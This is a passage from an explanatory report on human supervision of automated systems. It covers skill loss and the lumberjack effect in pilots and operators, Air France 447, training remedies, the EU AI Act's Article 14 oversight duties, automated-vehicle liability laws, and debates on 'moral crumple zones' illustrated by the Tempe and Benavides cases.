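The 2014 analysis by Linda Onnasch and colleagues, described in the previous section, measured how consistently this trade-off appeared across 18 experiments. It ranked the conditions in each experiment from least to most automated and calculated how closely that ranking matched their ranking by human performance. A score of +1 means more automation always went with better performance, and −1 means it always went with worse performance. The average was +0.51 while the automation worked, and −0.34 when it broke down and people had to do the task by hand. Researchers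 call this pattern the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

In the six experiments where automation went from analysing information to selecting an action, the averages were +0.68 and −0.90. But the second figure seems to rest on two experiments, because the others didn't measure manual performance after a breakdown. The method also uses only rankings, so it can't show whether people lost half a second or half a minute. The participants were students in 14 of the 18 experiments.

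Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested whether more automation makes expert operators worse at handling failures in a full nuclear control room simulator. Crews checked a pressure relief system, either by hand or with one of three levels of computerised help, and had to deal with a valve that failed to close. With more automation, they handled the failure no worse and scored better on a test of awareness, but they felt more out of the loop.

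Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the study had not tested a failure of the automation, because the valve that failed was part of the plant and the computerised help kept working throughout. They added that the awareness test covered which readings mattered, not what the readings were, and that eight crews might be too few to reveal a difference. These objections are fair, and the first is the most important.

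The same objection applies to *Impact of Automation*, a study of railway signallers by Balfe et al., because the automation was still running. The signallers reported less workload as automation increased, even when trains were disrupted, and their performance varied least at the highest level of automation. Both studies suggest that automation helps professionals deal with other people's failures and broken equipment, but they provide little evidence about what happens when the automation itself stops working.

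Jamieson and Skraaning have also questioned whether experiments on simpler tasks can predict performance in a complex plant. Their 2024 classification of automation failures draws on several airline accidents, and other researchers have objected that some of its definitions overlap. The effect is reasonably well supported in the laboratory, but nobody knows how large it is in a working control room.

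### Which skills fade and which last

Pilots are the best people to study for long-term loss of skill, because they learn to fly by hand and then spend most of their careers supervising an autopilot. In 1971 Richard Mengelkoch, Jack Adams and Albert Gainer trained people to fly on instruments and tested them again after four months without practice. They could still scan the instruments and handle the controls, but they were much worse at remembering and working out what to do, such as the next step in a procedure.

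Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, looked for the same pattern in 16 airline pilots who flew Boeing 747-400s and averaged almost 18,000 flying hours each. In a simulator, the researchers took away parts of the automation, including the flight director (a display that shows the pilot how to move the controls) and the computer that follows the route. A second pilot carried out instructions but offered no advice.

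| Task without automation | Pilots who practised it at least sometimes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Flying by hand without the flight director | 2 of 16 | Off course in 1 of 48 arrival tasks |
| Navigating by radio beacons | 0 of 16 | 15 of 16 pilots made at least one significant error |
| Recognising a faulty altimeter | 7 of 16 (faulty instruments in general) | 12 of 16 pilots strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude |

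The pilots could still operate the radio equipment, but they made mistakes when they had to keep track of where they were and what came next. Three descended below the minimum altitude for the approach, and six did not fly the published heading after abandoning the landing. All the pilots noticed that something was wrong with the altimeter, but five didn't compare it with the other altimeters, and all five strayed.

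Pilots sometimes performed worse with partial automation than with none. When climbing away from an abandoned landing, pilots who flew by hand but followed the flight director missed their target speed in 12 of 32 tasks, compared with 2 of 32 for pilots without it.

The researchers also asked the pilots roughly every two minutes what they were thinking about. The pilots were thinking about something unrelated to the flight 20 percent of the time with full automation, and 7 percent when they flew by hand without the flight director. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors. Pilots may keep their skills by following what the automation does, or less capable pilots may also be more easily distracted, and it is hard to tell which from 16 pilots.

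The study also had not tested the same pilots earlier, so it shows what they could do but not how much skill they had lost. A 1995 comparison by Patrick Veillette and colleagues partly fills this gap. It found that pilots of more automated aircraft handled the controls differently from pilots of less automated ones, especially in abnormal conditions. The *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013), by a working group of American regulators, manufacturers, airlines and researchers, cites this result. Nearly everyone the group interviewed mentioned a possible decline in manual skill, but few had direct evidence, because airlines don't usually measure it.

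Pilots seem to perform rare manoeuvres badly. When observers on ordinary flights saw an unstable approach, pilots abandoned the landing only 3 percent of the time. In 98 percent of those abandoned landings, they exceeded some limit, such as the maximum speed for the flaps.

### Air France 447

On the night of June 1, 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying at 35,000 feet from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The captain had gone to rest and left two co-pilots in charge. Ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The airspeed readings became inconsistent, and the autopilot disconnected. Less than four and a half minutes later, the aircraft hit the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board.

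The most complete account is BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French accident investigator.

| Time after the autopilot disconnected | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The co-pilot in the right seat takes the controls and starts to raise the nose |
| 11 seconds | The other co-pilot says that they have lost the speeds |
| 31 seconds | The airspeed on the left display is correct again |
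| 44 seconds | The nose is down to just over 6 degrees, and the wings are level enough to be under control |
| 46 seconds | The stall warning starts to sound continuously, and the co-pilot applies full thrust and raises the nose |
| About 1 minute 40 seconds | The captain returns, and the stall warning stops |
| About 2 minutes 10 seconds | The co-pilot lowers the nose, and the warning starts again |
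| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The aircraft hits the sea |

A wing stalls, losing much of its lift, when its angle to the oncoming air (the angle of attack) is too steep. Pilots recover by lowering the nose. The aircraft's computers normally prevent a stall, but they had switched to a backup mode without that protection when the airspeed readings disagreed.

The crew had enough time to respond correctly. The aircraft was flying steadily when the autopilot disconnected, and they mainly had to keep the nose and thrust close to where they were, which they could do immediately. Instead, one co-pilot raised the nose to 11 degrees within ten seconds, and the aircraft climbed and lost speed. Even then, the crew had 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning. The other co-pilot noticed the climb and asked his colleague several times to descend, and for a moment the aircraft was nearly back under control.

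The stall warning then sounded for 54 seconds while the angle of attack kept increasing. By the time the captain returned, it was more than 40 degrees, and the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. Recovery, if it was still possible, would have taken a firm and sustained push on the controls. More time would have helped little, because the crew did not know they were in a stall.

The aircraft's warnings made this harder to work out. As on the 737 MAX, one bad measurement set off several warnings at once. The stall warning also went silent when the measured airspeed fell so low that the computers rejected the data. When the co-pilot finally lowered the nose, the data became valid and the warning came back, so the correct action seemed to cause the problem. BEA's investigators also cite research showing that people under a heavy workload can miss a rare warning sound, especially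 if it contradicts what they see.

Some of this seems to fit Bainbridge's description of the operator. In the first seconds the co-pilot moved the stick rapidly from side to side, almost to its limits, as beginners do when they overcorrect. He had flown 368 hours in the previous six months, with 18 take-offs and 16 landings. Assuming he flew by hand for five minutes around each take-off and landing, he had less than three hours of manual flying, under 1 percent of his flying time, and all of it was at low altitude.

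Both co-pilots had practised the unreliable airspeed procedure in a simulator within the previous six months, but BEA found that neither had been trained to deal with unreliable airspeed at high altitude or to fly by hand there. The accident is therefore better evidence for Bainbridge's worry about people who never acquire the skill than for skill fading with disuse.

Their confusion was also fairly normal. The BEA compared accounts from crews who had survived 17 similar events. Few had used the unreliable airspeed procedure, and many had thought the stall warning was false. Some had concentrated first on holding the nose and thrust steady, which keeps an aircraft safe even if the pilot hasn't worked out what is wrong.

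The pilots in Casner and colleagues' simulator faced a similar failure, with every airspeed display wrong. Fifteen of the 16 followed the false readings until the stall warning went off, and half of them set it off at least four times. But 14 lowered the nose at the first warning. Because they were in a simulator, they were probably more prepared for trouble than the Air France crew, who were crossing an ocean at night.

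### The successes that accident files leave out

Accidents give a misleading idea of how people perform, because investigators rarely study flights on which nothing bad happened. The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group also looked at records from cockpit observers on ordinary flights. Pilots had to deal with a malfunction on 20 percent of those flights. Malfunctions played a part in more than half of the major incidents the group reviewed, but in only 15 percent of the accidents. The group regards those incidents as cases in which the pilots kept the malfunction from becoming an accident.

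Suppose that airlines operate a million flights, 200,000 of them have a malfunction, and crews mishandle two so badly that the aircraft crash. The 20 percent malfunction rate is real, but the other figures are hypothetical. Investigators would open files on the two crashes, while the other 199,998 flights might leave only a note for the mechanics. Anyone who judged pilots by the accident files would think that they mishandle every malfunction.

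The 20 percent figure also calls for some caution, because many malfunctions are minor and the aircraft would have landed safely even if the crew had ignored them. The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group complains that very few sources record what pilots do right, so nobody can say how many of these flights pilots saved.

Some successes are dramatic enough to be recorded. In January 2009, birds disabled both engines of a US Airways Airbus just after take-off from New York, and the captain landed it on the Hudson River. Everyone survived. The automation helped by keeping the angle of attack from becoming too steep. A year earlier, both engines of a British Airways Boeing 777 lost power just before landing at Heathrow. No crew had faced that before, but the pilots kept the aircraft under control until it hit the ground short of the runway, and everyone survived.

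No procedure fitted the Heathrow failure, and people contribute most in such situations. According to *The ironies of human factors* (2025), safety specialists tend to treat variation in how people work as a defect, although procedures and automation succeed only because people adapt them. Bainbridge noticed the same contradiction in control rooms, where companies train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence when the instructions are inadequate.

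More than 60 percent of the accident reports the working group reviewed identified a manual handling error, and in over half the pilots were out of the control loop. Pilots still cope well with most of what goes wrong, and their failures are concentrated in situations they seldom practise.

### Practice, drills and displays

The simplest remedy is to have people regularly do the job by hand. Bainbridge suggested a short period of hands-on control in every shift, and many airlines allow pilots to switch off some automation for practice. This costs little, but it exposes passengers or a working plant to mistakes by someone who is out of practice. Pilots also can't practice on some routes, which now require more precision than flying by hand allows. Practice helps only the skills people use. Casner and colleagues think that flying by hand while following the flight director probably does too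 little to keep pilots' instrument scanning sharp, and that navigation and diagnosis need more frequent practice than steering does.

Simulators can reproduce failures that would be too dangerous to practise for real, but people learn the particular exercise rather than how to handle failures in general. The Air France co-pilots had rehearsed unreliable airspeed at low altitude but did not recognise it at 35,000 feet. In the 747 study, pilots who had practised with puzzling instruments during airline training did no better than the others, perhaps because they had always practised the same few failures. Airlines could vary which failure occurs and when. Bainbridge similarly noted that no simulator can include faults nobody has foreseen, and recommended teaching general strategies instead. One such strategy is to hold the nose and thrust steady, then diagnose the problem.

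Cheap equipment is often good enough for training. Bainbridge thought that a very basic simulator could teach how a process behaves, and that only training for fast reactions needed an accurate one. Casner and colleagues likewise suggest that pilots could maintain their navigation and diagnosis skills on an ordinary computer.

Better displays can reduce how much an operator has to work out. An automatic controller can hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it reaches its limit and hands over a process that is already failing. Suppose a valve leaks a little more each day and the controller keeps the tank level constant by opening a second valve further. The level looks normal all week, but a display that also shows how far the second valve has opened would reveal the leak on the second or third day. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to monitor for such unusual movements and to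 "fail obviously".

The Air France autopilot failed obviously, but the pilots had no display of the angle of attack, the one number that would have shown the stall directly. The BEA asked regulators to consider requiring such a display. But a display can provide too much explanation. Bainbridge suspected that operators who never have to think about the information in front of them will learn less about the process.

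| Remedy | Airline pilots | Plant operators | Private drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual work on the job | Many airlines allow it | Depends on the plant | Whatever driving they do themselves |
| Simulator drills | Compulsory and regular | Compulsory at American nuclear plants, varies elsewhere | None required |
| Displays of what the automation is doing | Current mode, targets and warnings | Readings, trends and alarms | Usually a few symbols and a picture of nearby traffic |

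Since 2019, American airlines have had to train their pilots in simulators to recover from a full stall and to fly by hand without reliable airspeed. Operators at American nuclear plants take an operating test every year. Chemical plants that want to count an operator's response as a protection layer are supposed to have operators practise it, but not everyone in a control room has to pass an equivalent of the pilot's licence check.

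Private drivers usually pass one test, often decades before they buy a car that steers itself, and nobody checks whether they understand the automation. They probably won't forget how to steer as long as they still drive in town, but they have no experience of taking over in an emergency, and most will do it for the first time on a real road. Since people take over faster the second time, dealers could let new owners try a takeover in a basic simulator, or the car could issue a practice request on an empty road, before they face a real emergency.

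## What the law demands and who is held responsible

Regulators require airline pilots and nuclear operators to practise regularly. Recent laws on AI and automated vehicles require human supervisors, but they mostly specify what supervisors must be able to do and seldom how reliably they must do it.

### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is the broadest of these laws and sets strict conditions for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Suppliers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which includes the July 2026 amendments, lists five things the overseer must be able to do. The examples in the table are invented.

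| The overseer must be able to | Example for a grid operator with an AI adviser |
|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies | Know that the adviser has seen few storms in training |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Check the line loadings before accepting a plan |
| Interpret the output correctly | Know whether "95 percent" refers to the forecast or to the safety of the plan |
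| Decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output | Reject the plan, or switch a line back |
| Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | Turn the adviser off and plan by hand |

The supplier can build these measures into the system or specify measures for the customer to put in place. A separate article requires the customer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Both duties fall on companies, which can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, but the Act doesn't fine an employee who misses an error.

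Some of the five abilities are harder to provide than they sound. Awareness of automation bias probably does little by itself, since the San Antonio driver also knew his car's limits. A stop button helps only if engineers have designed a safe state for the system to stop in. An operator can turn off software that only gives advice without much risk, but turning off software that controls voltage could leave part of a grid with no control.

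Article 14 sets no minimum for the time an overseer has to respond or the share of errors they must catch. During the Iberian blackout, Spain's operators had the authority to connect shunt reactors but had only 57 seconds to do so before the first trip. A regulator could argue that people can't oversee a system "effectively" under such conditions, but the article leaves that open to interpretation.

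The Act imposes an extra requirement on systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, but not on infrastructure systems. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with exceptions for police and border control.

### Which infrastructure systems count as high-risk

The high-risk list covers AI used as a "safety component" in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A safety component directly protects people, property or the infrastructure itself, according to the Act's *Recital 55*. The law firm McCann FitzGerald calls this a "narrow gateway" in its *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* because a system must meet several conditions at once.

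The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* gives draft examples of what falls on each side.

| High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|
| Adjusts traffic lights to the traffic | Analyses traffic flow without changing anything |
| Monitors pressure in a drinking-water network | Predicts when a gas pipeline will need maintenance |
| Finds anomalies in grid data to support decisions about grid stability or shutdowns | Warns a grid control room of a likely outage |

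The Commission excludes the outage warning partly because a false warning wouldn't cause an outage. But automation bias can also lead operators to miss a problem when no warning appears, which can be worse, as FirstEnergy's operators found in 2003. The Commission's other reason is better. It assumes that the tool is one of several precautions and that the grid can run safely without it. That may be true when a company installs the tool but no longer true after operators have relied on it for five years.

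The distinction is also hard to apply. Another draft example excludes a tool that finds anomalies in grid data for a human operator to check, which sounds much like the high-risk example in the table. TenneT's GridOptions could fall into either category, since it helps operators decide how to load the grid but leaves every decision to them.

The duties were to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amending law that took effect on July 27 postponed them, as the law firm Cooley explains. They now apply to the listed infrastructure systems from December 2, 2027 and to AI in regulated products from August 2, 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026. Cars have their own approval rules, so Article 14 doesn't apply to them directly.

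One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards that suppliers could use to comply. Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one of the standards, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

### Who answers for an automated car

Vehicle laws name the responsible person more precisely, partly because traffic law has always required a driver. The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic requires every moving vehicle to have one. Under an amendment in force since July 2022, an automated driving system counts as meeting this requirement if it complies with national rules. Each country therefore has to decide who is responsible for what the car does.

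Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 divides automated cars into two groups. In the first, a person in the car, the "user-in-charge", can take control but isn't driving. A company must obtain authorisation for the car and is responsible for how it drives. The user is immune from prosecution for how the car drives itself, but remains responsible for matters such as insurance and children's seat belts. If the car issues a takeover request, which the Act calls a "transition demand", the immunity ends when the time allowed for responding runs out. The user doesn't lose immunity by failing to notice anything else, even a burst tyre, which SAE expects a Level 3 user to respond to.

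The second group has no user-in-charge, so a licensed operator must detect problems during the journey and respond to them. The operator is a company, which must show that it is reputable, financially sound and competent. The Act leaves response times and staff qualifications to later regulations. In June 2025 the government said it aimed to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027.

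Germany's 2021 law on driverless vehicles instead gives the job to a person, a "technical supervisor" who can deactivate the vehicle and approve manoeuvres it proposes. The supervisor doesn't have to watch the vehicle continuously. The vehicle must request help with enough time in reserve, although the law doesn't set a number of seconds. If the vehicle can't continue, it must reach a minimal risk condition by itself, and the supervisor must then contact the passengers immediately.

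German Level 3 drivers have less protection than British users-in-charge. German law still classes them as drivers and requires them to take over without being asked if they should have realized from obvious circumstances that something was wrong.

California's new rules, which its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted on April 28, 2026, are the most specific about how quickly companies must respond. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) describes a dedicated telephone line for emergency officials. Since July, companies have had to answer it within 30 seconds, and the person answering must know what the car is doing. During the San Francisco blackout, one city dispatcher waited 53 minutes. Companies will need spare staff to meet the limit in another blackout, because the calls arrive when the cars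 need the most help. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) adds that companies must direct their cars out of an area within two minutes when officials close it.

No such limit applies when the car itself sends a request for help. The California DMV's *Order to Adopt* requires a company's safety case to describe its response times, the average and maximum communication delays, and how it tested that the cars can cope with them. Companies can therefore choose their own response times but must justify them to the regulator.

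In California, remote drivers and the remote assistants who advise the car must both be able to immobilise it and bring it to a controlled stop. The DMV accepts foreign driving licences, which Senator Markey objects to in his report on remote staff. Only remote drivers of heavy vehicles have a legal limit on their working hours.

| Law | Who answers for the car | Required response time | Qualification |
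|---|---|---|---|
| UK, with a user-in-charge | The authorised company, until the time to take over runs out | Set when the car is authorised | User must have a licence and be fit to drive |
| UK, without one | Licensed operator | Not fixed in the Act | Company must be reputable, solvent and competent |
| Germany, driverless | Vehicle owner and technical supervisor, for their own duties | "Sufficient" reserve, no number | Relevant engineering degree or technician's qualification, driving licence and training |
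| California, driverless | Manufacturer | 30 seconds for emergency officials | Licence and training, plus three years' licence and no negligent-operator points for remote drivers |

Germany demands far more technical knowledge of remote supervisors than California does. That knowledge might help a supervisor diagnose a faulty sensor, but an engineering degree seems less useful for deciding whether a school bus has its stop arms out. Neither place requires companies to publish how often their remote staff get such decisions right.

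The United States has no comparable federal rule. In February 2026, a House subcommittee advanced the SELF DRIVE Act, which would require companies to prepare a safety case for their automated cars. The UN regulation on automated driving, which countries can object to until early 2027, also focuses on the vehicle and its manufacturer. It leaves the question of whom to prosecute to national law.

### The dispute over requiring an overseer

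Supporters of these duties argue that every automated system will eventually encounter a situation its designers didn't foresee, and that somebody must then have the authority to stop it. Naming a person also gives the police someone to call and investigators someone to question. The police officer in Austin needed help from someone at Waymo to move the company's car that was blocking an ambulance.

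An effective overseer needs more than authority. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), by Sarah Sterz and colleagues, sets out four conditions: the power to change the outcome, adequate information about the situation, self-control, and intentions that suit the role. Article 14 deals mainly with the first two. Mackworth's radar experiments suggest that a person can meet both and still stop paying attention within half an hour.

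Ben Green, an American researcher on technology policy, thinks that requiring human oversight can itself do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms in places such as courts and welfare offices. He argues that people can't do what these policies ask. They follow bad advice from algorithms, reject good advice and sometimes add biases of their own, and explanations of the advice don't reliably help.

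Green's second argument is that if the oversight doesn't work, the policy gives a false sense of security, and an agency can adopt an algorithm it could not have justified without the promise of a human check. When the algorithm causes harm, the agency and its supplier can blame the person who was supposed to catch the error.

The first argument is weaker in a good control room than in a welfare office. A welfare official who reviews a risk score may never find out whether the decision was right, while a plant operator can check a second gauge and often sees the result of an action within minutes. The argument is stronger when someone has to approve hundreds of AI proposals a day. People also struggle to judge a model's decision if they can't tell how the model reached it, according to an expert quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*.

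The second argument fits the Tempe crash and the 737 MAX rather well. Uber and Boeing both accepted a weaker design partly because they assumed a person would step in.

Defenders of Article 14 can reply that it doesn't allow oversight to replace good design. Separate requirements cover accuracy, robustness and risk management, and oversight is meant to deal with the risks that remain after those. Unreliable overseers can also still be useful. A reviewer who catches 60 percent of a system's wrong proposals prevents a good deal of harm, provided nobody uses the reviewer as an excuse to accept a worse system.

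In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argue that lawmakers often require a human without deciding what the human is for. Correcting errors requires time and expertise, while taking responsibility requires authority, and a single exhausted employee may have none of these.

Green would keep oversight but require an agency to first show why it needs the algorithm and produce evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then review the case before the agency went ahead. This rule reverses the burden of proof, so untested oversight would no longer count in the system's favour.

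The EU's unfinished standards are supposed to explain how to meet the requirement of effective oversight. For AI systems that advise people, they could require suppliers to report how many planted errors reviewers catch in the time they would have at work. Chemical plants are already supposed to do something similar before they count an operator's response as a protection layer.

Such tests would have the same limits as plant drills. They would need many repetitions to support even a modest claim, and they could include only errors that somebody had thought of, although one of the main reasons for having a human is to handle unexpected ones.

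### How blame fell after Tempe

Arizona prosecutors decided in March 2019 that they had no basis to charge Uber over the death of Elaine Herzberg. In 2020 they charged the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family within weeks of the crash.

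Prosecutors therefore charged only one of the parties that the National Transportation Safety Board had criticised, partly because criminal law focuses on individuals whose carelessness caused a death. It is easier to prove that an operator was watching a television show than that a particular manager's decision to cut the crew from two to one killed someone.

### The Benavides verdict

A civil jury in Florida divided responsibility differently. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo with Autopilot engaged when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph, as Electrek reports, and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

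McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's control of its own speed. Tesla argued that he alone was to blame. But he told the court that he had trusted the technology too much, and the plaintiffs claimed that Tesla's design had encouraged him to. According to the legal study site Quimbee, their experts identified three defects:

- Drivers could use Autopilot on any road with lane markings, although Tesla had designed it for divided highways with limited access.
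- If the car switched Autopilot off because a driver's hands had been off the wheel for too long, the driver could get it back immediately by shifting into park and then into drive.
- The system neither warned McGee nor braked when it detected obstacles.

Judge Beth Bloom let the main design claims go to trial in June 2025. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that earlier Autopilot cases had involved the car's own occupants, while Benavides was a bystander. This difference may have mattered, because nobody could say she had accepted the risks of using Autopilot. In 2023 a California jury found for Tesla in a case over a driver's death.

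In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible and McGee 67 percent. It valued the victims' losses at about $129 million, so Tesla's share was:

0.33 × $129 million ≈ $42.6 million

The jury then added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a company rather than compensate victims. Tesla therefore owed about $243 million, roughly three-quarters of the total award, although the jury had assigned it a third of the fault. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs.

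Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal (2026). She had sanctioned Tesla in October 2025 over its conduct in the case. Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court.

Business groups have joined the appeal on Tesla's side. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that no car sold in 2019 would have prevented the crash. Florida law judges a product by the knowledge available when the company made it, and the brief says the features the plaintiffs wanted, such as a driver-monitoring camera and limits on where Autopilot works, were not standard in the industry. It warns that companies may leave out new safety features altogether if juries punish them for not adding more.

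The claim about industry practice is only partly convincing. General Motors had sold its Super Cruise system since 2017 with a camera that monitored the driver, and had restricted it to mapped highways. Both features were unusual in 2019 but clearly feasible. The argument about causation is stronger. A driver who pressed the accelerator while searching the floor might have crashed in any car, and nobody can know whether McGee would have kept his eyes on the road if Autopilot had been unavailable there.

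The punitive damages may be easier to overturn than the finding of fault. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) points out that the jury held the driver mainly responsible. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, according to 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). That limit would reduce the total Tesla owes to about $170 million. A Florida bill stalled in March 2026 that would restrict the liability of makers of driver assistance systems, but its sponsor can reintroduce it.

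European courts would treat such a case differently under the EU's revised product liability directive, which covers software and applies to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. If a defect helped cause a bystander's injury, the manufacturer owes full compensation even if a driver was also at fault, but can then try to recover some of the money from the driver.

### Testing the "moral crumple zone"

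The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls what Green fears a "moral crumple zone". *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares the human operator to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. The operator takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it. Her main examples are Three Mile Island and Air France 447, where early accounts focused more on the operators' mistakes than on the instruments that had misled them.

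The idea applies only when the operator had limited control and blame shifted away from others who deserved some of it. These two conditions need separate tests.

The Tempe crash meets the second test more clearly than the first, because Vasquez, the operator, was the only person prosecuted, despite Uber's own failings. But an attentive operator would probably have had time to react. Months of uneventful driving make inattention likely, which is a good reason to blame Uber as well, but it doesn't mean she had no control.

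Benavides fits Elish's idea poorly. McGee could have kept his eyes on the road, but the jury still found Tesla at fault as well. If the Eleventh Circuit rules that a driver's recklessness frees the manufacturer from liability, the case will look much more like Elish's examples. Tesla sought that result when it argued that McGee deserved all the blame.

The British immunity is the most direct attempt to remove the crumple zone by law, since prosecutors can't hold a user-in-charge responsible for the car's own driving. It doesn't apply to Level 2 cars, where the driver remains responsible for everything, and it ends when the takeover period runs out. Too short a period would recreate the crumple zone, because someone who had been legally watching a film would become responsible for the car before they understood its situation. UN Regulation 157's minimum of 10 seconds is less than the 12 to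 15 seconds that distracted drivers in one simulator study needed to check a mirror and the speedometer.

Remote staff could be the next people held responsible. California sends notices of traffic violations to the manufacturer, although they carry no set penalty, and Germany requires the vehicle's owner to insure the technical supervisor against claims. Insurance pays for damage but can't protect anyone from a criminal charge. The agent in Michigan who gave a Waymo car the wrong answer about a school bus had seconds to judge a scene the software had selected and presented. No child was hurt, so no court has had to decide how much the agent would have been to blame.
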